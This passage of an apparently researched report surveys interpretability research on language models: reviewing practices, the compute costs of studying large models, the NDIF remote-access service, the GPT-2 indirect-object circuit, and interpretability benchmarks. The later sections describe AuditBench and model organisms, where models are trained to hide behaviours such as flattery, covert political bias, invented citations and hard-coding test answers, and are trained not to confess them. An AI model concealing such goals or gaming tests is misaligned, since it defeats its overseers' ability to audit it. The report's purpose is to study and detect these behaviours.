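ARR has since begun testing REVAS, an automatic checker developed at TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI. Reviewers can paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review and receive comments on it. ARR reports that in March 2026 the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews for problems such as vagueness. The reviews scored better after reviewers revised them, but by the tool's own measure. In May the developers added checks for ten of the 17 discouraged objections, including all five in the table above.

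REVAS receives only the text of the review, so it can detect when a reviewer asks for a larger model without saying why, but it cannot check whether the paper's claim depends on one. ARR planned to judge the larger trial partly by whether authors' complaints changed.

### Reviewers with no interest in the question

A reviewer can follow all the guidelines and still have no interest in the paper. *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?* (Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers, 2022) reports a survey of the NLP community from late 2021. It analyses 180 responses, 73 from authors, 77 from reviewers and 30 from area chairs. Over a third of the authors surveyed had received a review of their latest submission from someone who lacked either expertise or interest.

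Of the reviewers surveyed, 54% had been assigned papers in the right area whose subject did not interest them, for instance because they would have preferred "another NLP task, model, or data", and 45% had reviewed a paper whose research question did not interest them. Just over 27% of authors reported having had an uninterested reviewer.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers recruited through flyers, mailing lists and Twitter, and expected people with grievances to be more likely to respond. Only about a fifth of authors and reviewers reported no problems in their latest experience. The "another task, model, or data" answer also combines three preferences, so it doesn't show how many reviewers wanted a different model, let alone a larger one.

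The survey is more useful for understanding how a new question could be at a disadvantage. When asked what should matter in matching reviewers to papers, respondents gave the highest rating to experience with the same task (3.95 out of 5), compared with 3.72 for experience with the same method and 1.99 for the automatic similarity scores that conferences rely on. Chairs can find many reviewers with the right experience for a study of a standard task, but there may be hardly any for a study of whether a model conceals a behaviour, so that paper is more likely to go to somebody who has experience only with its method. The most common complaint in the authors' written comments was that reviewers expected a certain kind of research, although only six people made it.

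Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers warn that such mismatches could systematically disadvantage less popular topics. Their survey did not compare topics, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured. The survey also predates the contribution-type matching at ACL 2023, which was meant to address this problem. In a survey after that conference, 28.4% of the reviewers who answered still reported some mismatch of topic, but only 10.4% reported a mismatch with the type of contribution. It may therefore have been easier to find willing reviewers for interpretability work in general than for unfamiliar questions within it.

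### Public reviews of interpretability papers

Studies of reviews at machine learning conferences do not show how often reviewers of interpretability papers ask for a larger model or doubt the work's practical use. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a procedure for listing every separate criticism in a review, with a short quotation, and sorting it into one of 17 categories. A request for a larger model could fall under experimental scope, generalisation or scalability, and doubts about practical use have no category of their own. The procedure would need only small changes to count both kinds of comment.

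Future data releases from ARR-DC can also include the problems that authors flagged. A researcher could use those flags to check whether authors report unjustified requests for experiments more often for interpretability papers than for other papers, and then read the requests to count how many are about size.

The paper that first described the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 appeared in 2023 at ICLR, which publishes its reviews. The chairs named overstated claims and a thin discussion of limitations among the reviewers' major concerns, and asked for substantial rewriting. They did not name the model's size as a major concern, although it has only about 0.1 billion parameters.

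One critical reviewer noticed that the authors had described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but had tested only whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". The reviewer also questioned their use of an average across sentences, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The first objection led the authors to clarify what they had tested, and neither objection required a larger model or a more consequential task. One famous paper accepted at a machine learning conference is weak evidence about NLP reviewers, but these reviewers largely did what ARR now recommends. They checked whether the authors had supported their claim and did not object to their choice of question.

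## Counts of the models studied and the effect of computing costs

The researchers who found the indirect object identification circuit studied GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary laptop. Their choice does not show whether they could have afforded a larger model. Counts of the models in interpretability papers show how often researchers chose small ones, and surveys of researchers' hardware show how far cost could explain those choices.

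### The 184-paper survey

The main count comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for running experiments inside large models remotely. The team started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 interpretability survey by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded surveys, tutorials, software reports and other papers without experiments on models. They also excluded papers from before 2019 and papers that covered only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers.

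For each paper, the team looked up the score of the largest open-weight model studied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The scores came from two public leaderboards, and the team averaged them if both listed the model. A few models, mostly relatives of BERT, appeared on neither, so the team gave each one the score of the model closest to it in size.

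In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40%. Meta announced the open model LLaMA that month, and its 65-billion-parameter version scored above 60%. A small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

The team also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied. By 2024, the ratio had grown to 10.3. Researchers may still have moved to larger models over those years, but more slowly than developers did.

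The borrowed scores probably matter little, because even the largest BERT is so small that almost any model of similar size would score close to chance. The sampling matters more, because survey authors tend to cite the paper that introduced a method, and researchers often introduce methods on small models. A later paper that applies the same method to a larger model is less likely to appear in the survey.

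Timing also inflates the figure somewhat. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median project length of 123 days, based on a survey of authors, so some papers from the spring of 2023 must have begun before anyone outside Meta could use LLaMA.

### Why the count cannot identify a cause

Researchers may choose GPT-2 because reviewers know it, because their laboratory owns only one graphics card, or because they want to check every attention head. Papers written for any of these reasons look the same in the survey. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the explanation. This is reasonable, but they were also presenting a service designed to remove those obstacles.

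Lack of hardware is a weak explanation for many of the later papers on models below the 40% line. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60% and runs on one good desktop graphics card, so researchers could have used a small model that was above the line. Someone who started a simple probing study on GPT-2 in 2024 probably had another reason for choosing it, such as comparison with earlier results.

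The count also mixes papers from NLP venues with papers from machine learning conferences and company websites, so it cannot show whether NLP venues are unusual. The team released its data with the paper, so anyone could sort the 184 papers by venue and by the authors' employers, then check whether NLP papers used smaller models than other papers by university authors from the same year. That would test venue incentives much better than the overall percentage does.

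### Newer evidence on model size

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. By 2024 even the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored about 50% on MMLU, so a score of 40% no longer separates capable models from weak ones. *NDIF* (Northeastern University, 2026), the NDIF team's conference abstract for neuroscientists, still cites the survey's 184 papers as evidence of a 40% gap in MMLU performance between commonly studied and frontier models.

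*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) provides a smaller but more recent tally of 16 studies that describe in words what parts of a model, such as neurons or SAE features, respond to. None of the models it lists as objects of study has more than about nine billion parameters. But half of the studies include Llama 3.1 8B or a Gemma 2 model, all of which would clear the 40% line. Researchers using this technique moved to more capable models without moving to much larger ones.

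Most of these studies used a far larger model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the descriptions, which only requires sending it text.

Researchers with plentiful hardware did not always study large models. In the earliest of the automated studies, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Each neuron needed its own description, so this kind of method takes more work on a larger model at every stage, including checking.

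### Memory for weights and activations

A researcher has to load a model's weights before studying its internals. The last two columns give the smallest number of graphics cards that could hold the weights at two bytes per parameter, with no allowance for other memory use.

| Parameters | Weights | 24 GB desktop cards | 80 GB data-centre cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 small) | 0.25 GB | 1 | 1 |
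| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 6 | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 34 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 84 | 25 |

An 80-gigabyte A100 card cost about $19,000 in 2024, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). At that price, the cards for a 70-billion-parameter model cost $38,000 and those for a trillion-parameter model cost $475,000, excluding the computers that house them.

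Researchers can reduce the cost by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single 48-gigabyte card, which cost about $4,800. The rounding slightly changes the activations, so a careful researcher would check that it has not changed the result.

Activations take up space too. The residual stream is the list of numbers that passes through the model and that each layer reads and adds to. Saving it after every layer takes

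bytes = tokens × layers × width × 2,

where the width is the length of the list. For a million tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-2 small needs 10⁶ × 12 × 768 × 2 bytes, or about 18 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 10⁶ × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 terabytes. That is 71 times as much, for a model with more than 560 times as many parameters.

The method determines how much of this a researcher needs. To train a probe to detect lying on 10,000 answers, a researcher may only need to save the activations at the last token of each answer. Even for the Llama model, these take up 13 gigabytes for all 80 layers, or 0.16 gigabytes for one layer. If the model's weights fit in memory, the rest of the project takes very little computing.

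An SAE requires much more storage and computation. Saving the activations for a billion tokens from one layer of the same model would take about 16 terabytes. The researcher can discard activations after using them, but must then run the model again for every new attempt. An SAE with 16 features for each number in the residual stream also needs about 2.1 billion weights per layer (2 × 8,192 × 131,072). A full set for all 80 layers would have about 172 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

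Studying some safety questions also requires retraining a model, for example to plant a hidden behaviour. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores gradients and other running values along with the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, or fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Researchers can often use far less memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

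High computing costs affect some safety questions more than others. They are a poor reason for testing a lie-detecting probe only on a seven-billion-parameter model, but a good reason for not training sparse autoencoders on every layer of a much larger one.

### What academics can run

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents typically had one to eight graphics cards for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. More than half (57%) used their cards to analyse models, which is the kind of work this report covers.

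Four 80-gigabyte cards have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model with room for experiments. Many respondents had smaller cards or had to share them, and some waited two or three days for a turn. An interpretability project may need hundreds of short runs, each based on the results of the last, so waits that long make the work painfully slow for any model too large for the researcher's own machine.

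Larger models also have to run across several machines, and 41% of respondents said that their institution's cluster did not support this. One said that the machines had no connection between them, "which is a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". A 405-billion-parameter model needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and a single machine with eight 80-gigabyte cards has 640, so these researchers could not load the model however many machines their university owned.

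Hao and colleagues reached a similar figure from 5,889 papers on large pretrained models, accepted between 2022 and 2024 at eight conferences, including ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL. Only about one in six papers reported how many graphics cards were used, and the median among those was four. This is probably too low. When the researchers compared 140 papers' published numbers with the authors' own accounts, 46% of authors said they had used more cards than the paper indicated.

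The evidence on the gap between universities and companies is mixed. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive notable models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams'. But Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of graphics cards. Averages also don't show how much hardware is concentrated in a few teams. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) found that 15 of the 312 members of the NLP community surveyed in 2021 had access to 85.6% of all the graphics cards reported.

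Much of the divide that Besiroglu and colleagues describe concerns training new models, but most interpretability researchers analyse models that someone else has trained. They are affected more by their dependence on what companies release, and a company can redirect a good deal of academic research by publishing one convenient model. Google released BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. BERT was free and manageable in size, and each new paper gave later ones a point of comparison.

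### Whether conferences reward expensive work

If reviewers preferred small models, papers that used less hardware should be accepted at least as often as others. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with rejected and withdrawn ones at ICLR, the only one of their eight conferences that publishes both. The rejected papers had used somewhat less computing power on average, but the two distributions were very similar. The paper's introduction links greater access to hardware with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but the data cannot support that claim without rejected papers from the other seven.

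Authors report pressure to run larger experiments. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 30.1% had received a review in the previous three years that asked for experiments they could not afford. About two-thirds considered the criticism unjustified, though authors are not neutral judges of such reviews. About a third said they "often" or "always" felt that the community would have valued their work more if they had had more computing power.

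This counts against the view that reviewers keep interpretability researchers on small models. Reviewers' requests for more experiments could still have that effect indirectly. A student who expects such requests has a reason to pick a topic where they can be met by testing another small model rather than a larger one. In the same survey, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest numbers of graphics cards but the least trouble running the experiments they needed, perhaps because they had learned to choose projects that fit their budgets.

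### Hardware, engineering effort and closed weights

Hardware is the most obvious of three limits that a researcher can run into when trying to study a larger model. Governments, unlike conferences, can buy graphics cards for researchers. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the US National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. OpenMined's *Two Years In* lists similar programmes in Britain, the European Union, India and Japan, and notes that poorly resourced institutions make up only a fraction of the American programme's users.

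Engineering effort limits even researchers who have enough hardware. Someone has to divide a very large model among many GPUs, synchronize the parts and write experimental code that still finds the right activations. A company can employ specialists for this, but in a university the work often falls to a doctoral student, who gets little credit for it.

Conferences have the most influence here because they can publish and reward tools. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 1.5% of papers were mainly about software toolkits. NAACL 2022 tried badges as a reward, giving out 175 for releasing code and 98 for releasing trained models. Lee and colleagues proposed that reviewers consider an author's computing budget before requesting more experiments. In their survey, 83.7% of respondents wanted reviewers to justify such requests.

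The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) reminds its reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale computing power. It accepts that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale, and asks reviewers to "make a bet on them" anyway. This is fair to authors and may be the only way to keep most universities involved. It could also make small-model papers easier to publish, which is part of what the critics complain about. They would presumably want some expectation that somebody will eventually check the results on a larger model.

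Outsiders can study the inside of a closed model only if the company that owns it lets them, however much money or skill they have. Conferences can do little to encourage this beyond crediting companies that cooperate. A company could let researchers read and change activations on its own servers without handing over the weights, so the technical obstacle is smaller than it may seem. Anthropic built a system of this kind, called Garçon, for its own staff. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes the software behind NDIF as a way to give outsiders similar access.

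### An experiment on NDIF, step by step

NDIF offers this access for open-weight models. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*. A researcher could use NDIF to find where a model keeps the location of a landmark. She would give the model two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Colosseum is in and the other about the Louvre, then copy the activations for "Colosseum" at one layer into the same layer of the Louvre sentence. If the model completes that sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris", that layer carried the information.

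She writes the experiment on her laptop with NNsight, a free software library. The laptop downloads the shape of every layer in the model but none of the weights. When she writes the instruction to copy the activations, NNsight adds it to a list of operations instead of running it. This list, called an intervention graph, records where each operation reads from the model and where it writes back. She can check that the shapes match before using any expensive hardware.

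When the code is complete, she sets NNsight to run it remotely. The library converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. A very large model is spread across many cards, and each card receives the whole graph. The server starts running the model on her sentences, gathers the complete activations at the chosen layer, makes the copy, redistributes the result among the cards and finishes the run. It returns only what she asked to save, which here is the model's answer.

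A researcher's changes to a model on NDIF apply only to her run, so the next user gets the original model. The main saving comes from users sharing one loaded copy. On an ordinary university cluster, every researcher loads a separate copy, and larger models take longer to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both arrangements on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using 32 sentences from the indirect object identification dataset. Sending the work to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but it was faster overall for models with about three billion parameters or more.

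Remote access is better suited to methods that return very little data, such as an answer or a probe's score. Downloading the 1.3 terabytes of Llama activations calculated earlier would take about six hours at 60 megabytes per second, the connection speed in one of the team's tests. Users can avoid this download by training the probe on the server. The team provides sample code for that and for training small sets of added weights, which could help researchers plant a behaviour in a model too large for their own machines.

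### Use of the service

In April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that had used its service, at conferences including EMNLP and the main machine learning venues. A June copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, gives a total of more than 110, but that includes papers that used only NNsight. Anyone can run NNsight on their own computer, so many of those papers may be about small models.

Neither total separates work on a model with 405 billion parameters from work on one with eight billion. Some users would also have found another way to study a large model. The 2026 abstract from the NDIF team mentions research on how models represent concepts in several languages, reason about other people's beliefs and process sentences. Those examples were meant for neuroscientists, so they are weak evidence of how many users study deception or hidden behaviours.

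A better test would compare American universities with those elsewhere, because NDIF's publicly funded hardware is, according to its *The Fabric*, for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator. If access was the main obstacle, interpretability papers from American universities should have moved to larger models faster than similar papers from elsewhere once the service opened. New computing programmes in other countries would blur the comparison, but a large effect should still be visible. If American researchers kept studying eight-billion-parameter models, habits and incentives would be more plausible explanations.

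### Open-weight models in 2026

Models have kept growing. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and developers were still releasing open-weight models of that size in 2026. Many of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests but hardly reduces the memory they need, because the next token may require different weights.

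Almost none of the academic researchers in these surveys could run a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes 500 gigabytes, which exceeds the 320 gigabytes of memory on four large cards but would fit on a machine with eight. A well-equipped university group could therefore run the compressed version, with limited memory left for experiments. The typical group could run a compressed 405-billion-parameter model, which takes about 200 gigabytes, if its four cards were in one machine.

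Even NDIF is near the limit of the model size its hardware can hold. The June copy of its home page lists Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 among the available models, and describes the main hardware as one machine with eight H200 cards. The cards have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would not fit.

The model would fit easily on DeltaAI, a public supercomputer in Illinois that also supports NDIF. NCSA, the centre that runs it, lists 608 processors with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory each, and 21 of them could hold the model's weights. So American academics as a group have access to enough hardware for the largest open models. An individual student still needs an allocation of time on the machine and someone who knows how to spread a model across its processors.

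## Standard tasks and benchmarks for interpretability methods

Even researchers with enough compute to study larger models may prefer GPT-2 small, because others have already explained how it performs certain tasks. New methods for finding circuits need to be tested on such cases. A method will produce some circuit for any model, and without a known or checkable answer, nobody can tell whether that circuit is correct.

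This need favours short tasks built from templates. When the correct output is a single word, a program can score thousands of attempts. When all the prompts share a template, a researcher can change only one name and compare the model's activations position by position. The model also has to perform the task reliably, which excludes most hard tasks for small models. The question of whether a model is deceiving its user fits none of these conditions well.

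### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

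To measure success, they used the scores, or logits, that the model gives to each possible next word:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model assigned the correct name a higher probability in 99.3% of cases.

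The researchers then used activation patching, the technique in the Colosseum example, to find the attention heads responsible. They replaced one head's output on a prompt with its output on a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the head had been carrying information needed for the task. They also restricted each replacement to particular routes through the model, a refinement they called path patching, to separate a head's direct effect from its effect on other heads.

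"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few late attention heads copy a name into the answer. Earlier heads keep those heads from attending to "John", and still earlier ones detect that "John" has appeared before. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. One group makes the right answer less likely, and another takes over the copying only when the usual heads fail.

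To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all the heads outside it with averages. The logit difference was still 87% of its original value, so the circuit was reasonably faithful to the model. But a simpler circuit, without the backup and opposing heads, came even closer to the original value. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

For a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging choice, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. They reported that the circuit fails this hardest test, though it is still a good partial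 explanation.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also used its circuit to predict a mistake. GPT-2 small relies on spotting the repeated name, so adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well made it prefer the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time instead of less than 1%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

### How one circuit became an answer key

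Other researchers soon needed known circuits to test automatic circuit-finding methods against, and this was one of the few that had already been found by hand. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that earlier evaluations relied mostly on such hand-found circuits, which may not be the ones the models use. If a method correctly found a backup head missing from the published list, its score would have dropped.

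The task has remained popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies it again in GPT-2 small and gives sensible reasons for the choice: the answer is one token, the template varies in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there is earlier work to compare with. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the original paper's 99.3%. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, because ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other word. Results from two papers on the same task may therefore be less comparable than they appear.

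Using a well-known circuit as a test causes another problem now that researchers use language models to automate interpretability, because a model could pass the test from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, lists its "canonical" heads and cites the published work, although it credits Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

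### Benchmarks with several tasks

Since 2024, researchers have built broader tests. InterpBench supplies models whose circuits are known in advance. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods across several tasks and models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler ways of detecting concepts and steering models.

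| Benchmark | Models | What a method must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | 86 tiny models trained to contain a chosen circuit | Find the circuit | How well it ranks true connections above false ones |
| MIB | GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and one model with a planted circuit | Find a circuit, or locate a concept within the activations | Whether changing the chosen parts has the expected effect |
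| SAEBench | Mainly Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M | Represent concepts cleanly in an SAE | Eight separate measures |
| AxBench | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Detect a concept, or make the model write about it | Accuracy for detection, a language model's ratings for steering |

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench mostly from small programs whose steps they knew, training a model to carry out each one. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the model unless its output changed as the program's would have. They also penalised it if components outside the planned circuit affected the output. They tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method. Earlier tests with hand-found circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two.

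Mueller and colleagues scored circuits in ordinary models, where nobody has the full answer. They defined the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that does nothing useful scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. They measured *f* for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and one of their two final scores is the average distance from 1.

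On the well-known indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had an average distance of 0.75, and the best method reached 0.02. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, random circuits had an average distance of 0.74, and the best method reached 0.18. The first task is nearly solved by this measure, so it is now of little use for comparing good methods.

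MIB also shows that the choice of model limits which tasks researchers can study. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the indirect object prompts right, but no more than 10% on any of the benchmark's other tasks, which cover arithmetic, multiple choice and science. Researchers who choose GPT-2 small because it needs little compute can therefore study very few of these tasks. Mueller and colleagues included two familiar tasks and two that interpretability researchers had seldom studied, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to those tasks.

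### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the MIB benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams looked for circuits, and their best results came from combining several methods or discarding connections whose effects varied between examples. No entry was best on both of the benchmark's scores.

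The fourth team tried to locate concepts, such as which continent a city is in, and raised the average success rate for continents on the Llama model from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that the most flexible of the new methods might "find" a concept that the model does not use. A competitor could therefore score higher on the leaderboard by building a better decoder, without learning anything more about the model.

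In the published results, all three circuit teams reported scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where there was little left to gain on one of the two measures. Only one reported scores for that task in the Gemma and Llama models, and none reported any for the harder science questions, where there was much more room for improvement. Critics of benchmark culture would expect this pattern, but Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory, running time or access to graphics cards before the deadline could explain the missing entries, and the results don't show whether habit or these limits were responsible.

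### Simple baselines and the case of sparse autoencoders

Shared scores can also show that a popular method does worse than expected. Many researchers had improved SAEs by making them reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that gains on this measure did not reliably carry over to more practical measures. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features, so a developer who looked only at the usual score would have rejected it.

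One of SAEBench's eight measures is directly linked to safety. It tests whether suppressing certain SAE features makes a model fail questions from a benchmark on dangerous biology without losing its other knowledge. SAEBench also requires every evaluation to run automatically and finish within one to two hours per SAE. These requirements are reasonable for a tool intended for daily use, but they exclude any investigation that takes a week, as a search for a hidden goal might.

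AxBench compared SAEs with methods that don't use them. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a recipe, and tried to make it include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that discussed the bridge but ignored the recipe request got zero.

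Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was the subtraction of average activations described in the opening section, which takes a few lines of code. SAEs were not competitive on either task. This was awkward because researchers had put so much effort into SAEs, and they might have taken much longer to notice the problem if each new SAE had still been compared only with earlier ones.

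Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since changed part of this verdict in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to choose and describe the SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues had given labelled examples to the competing methods, whereas SAEs learn their features without labels. Much of the gap seems to have come from picking the wrong features. However, Mueller and colleagues also used supervision to select features, and found SAE features no better than the model's own neurons for locating known concepts.

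These comparisons leave out the main reason a safety researcher might want an SAE, which is to discover something nobody thought to label. A benchmark that starts from a list of concepts doesn't score such discoveries.

### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the *AuditBench* test by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing, which produced 56 models. They also released versions based on a 14-billion-parameter model, which are much easier for a university group to run.

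The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used any extra tool it had, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools worked without access to the model's internals. The best one used a second language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and it raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped with some models. For example, the agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 of 16 without them. With the text-completion tool, it did so in 15 of 16. Steering the target towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they did not have.

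Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. SAEs surfaced features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. The results therefore measure a tool together with its user, which is closer to real auditing than measuring a probe's accuracy but makes the tool's own contribution harder to judge.

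AuditBench shows that researchers can turn a safety question into a repeatable test on a fairly large model. It also sets a demanding baseline for interpretability methods, because an auditor has no reason to read activations if a few hundred well-chosen prompts reveal more.

### Whether planted answers resemble natural ones

Nobody knows exactly what a normally trained model has learned, so InterpBench and AuditBench use models that researchers have trained to learn a chosen algorithm or behaviour, which makes the correct answer known. The standard objection is that ordinary training might have produced something different, and the deliberate training may also leave traces in the model that ordinary training would not.

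In one example that Gupta and colleagues examined, their model's weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. Circuit-finding methods also gave results on their models that were closer to those on ordinarily trained models than results on models compiled directly from programs were. But their models had unusually small gradients (measures of how a small change in one part of a model affects its output), which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

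One of MIB's results is more worrying. Mueller and colleagues tested a slow method that patches every connection and measures the effect exactly. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it achieved or tied for the best scores. On the model with a planted circuit for the same task, it ranked true connections above false ones less well than a random ordering did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). They suspect that they ran the method on too few examples because it is so slow. Even so, someone who had tested it only on the planted model would have rejected one of the best methods for GPT-2 small.

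The same problem affects larger models with planted behaviours, often called model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The training had made the models worse at general conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues trained new versions with the same rules, using a gentler method based on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, a tool that reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output, tended to recover more of the rule in models where this method restored more general ability.

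Crudely planting behaviours in a model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, but it can also make one look better. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually. Researchers can't correct for this error unless they know whether it favours the tool.

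Defenders of planted answers reply that without them, a researcher can show that an explanation is plausible, or that it predicts the effect of some interventions, but not that it is true. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method which fails on their tiny, simple models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails, unless the failure comes from an oddity such as small gradients. Success on the small models is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on larger ones.

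The most convincing response so far is to plant the same behaviour in several ways and check which conclusions hold every time. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Most tools that helped the agent with the easiest type made no difference on the hardest or made the agent worse, so a benchmark with only the easiest type would have been badly misleading. Wang, Bau and Wallace also recommend checking each model for damage and blending its weights back towards the original model's, which preserves more of its normal behaviour but somewhat weakens the planted behaviour.

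### Who created the narrow tasks

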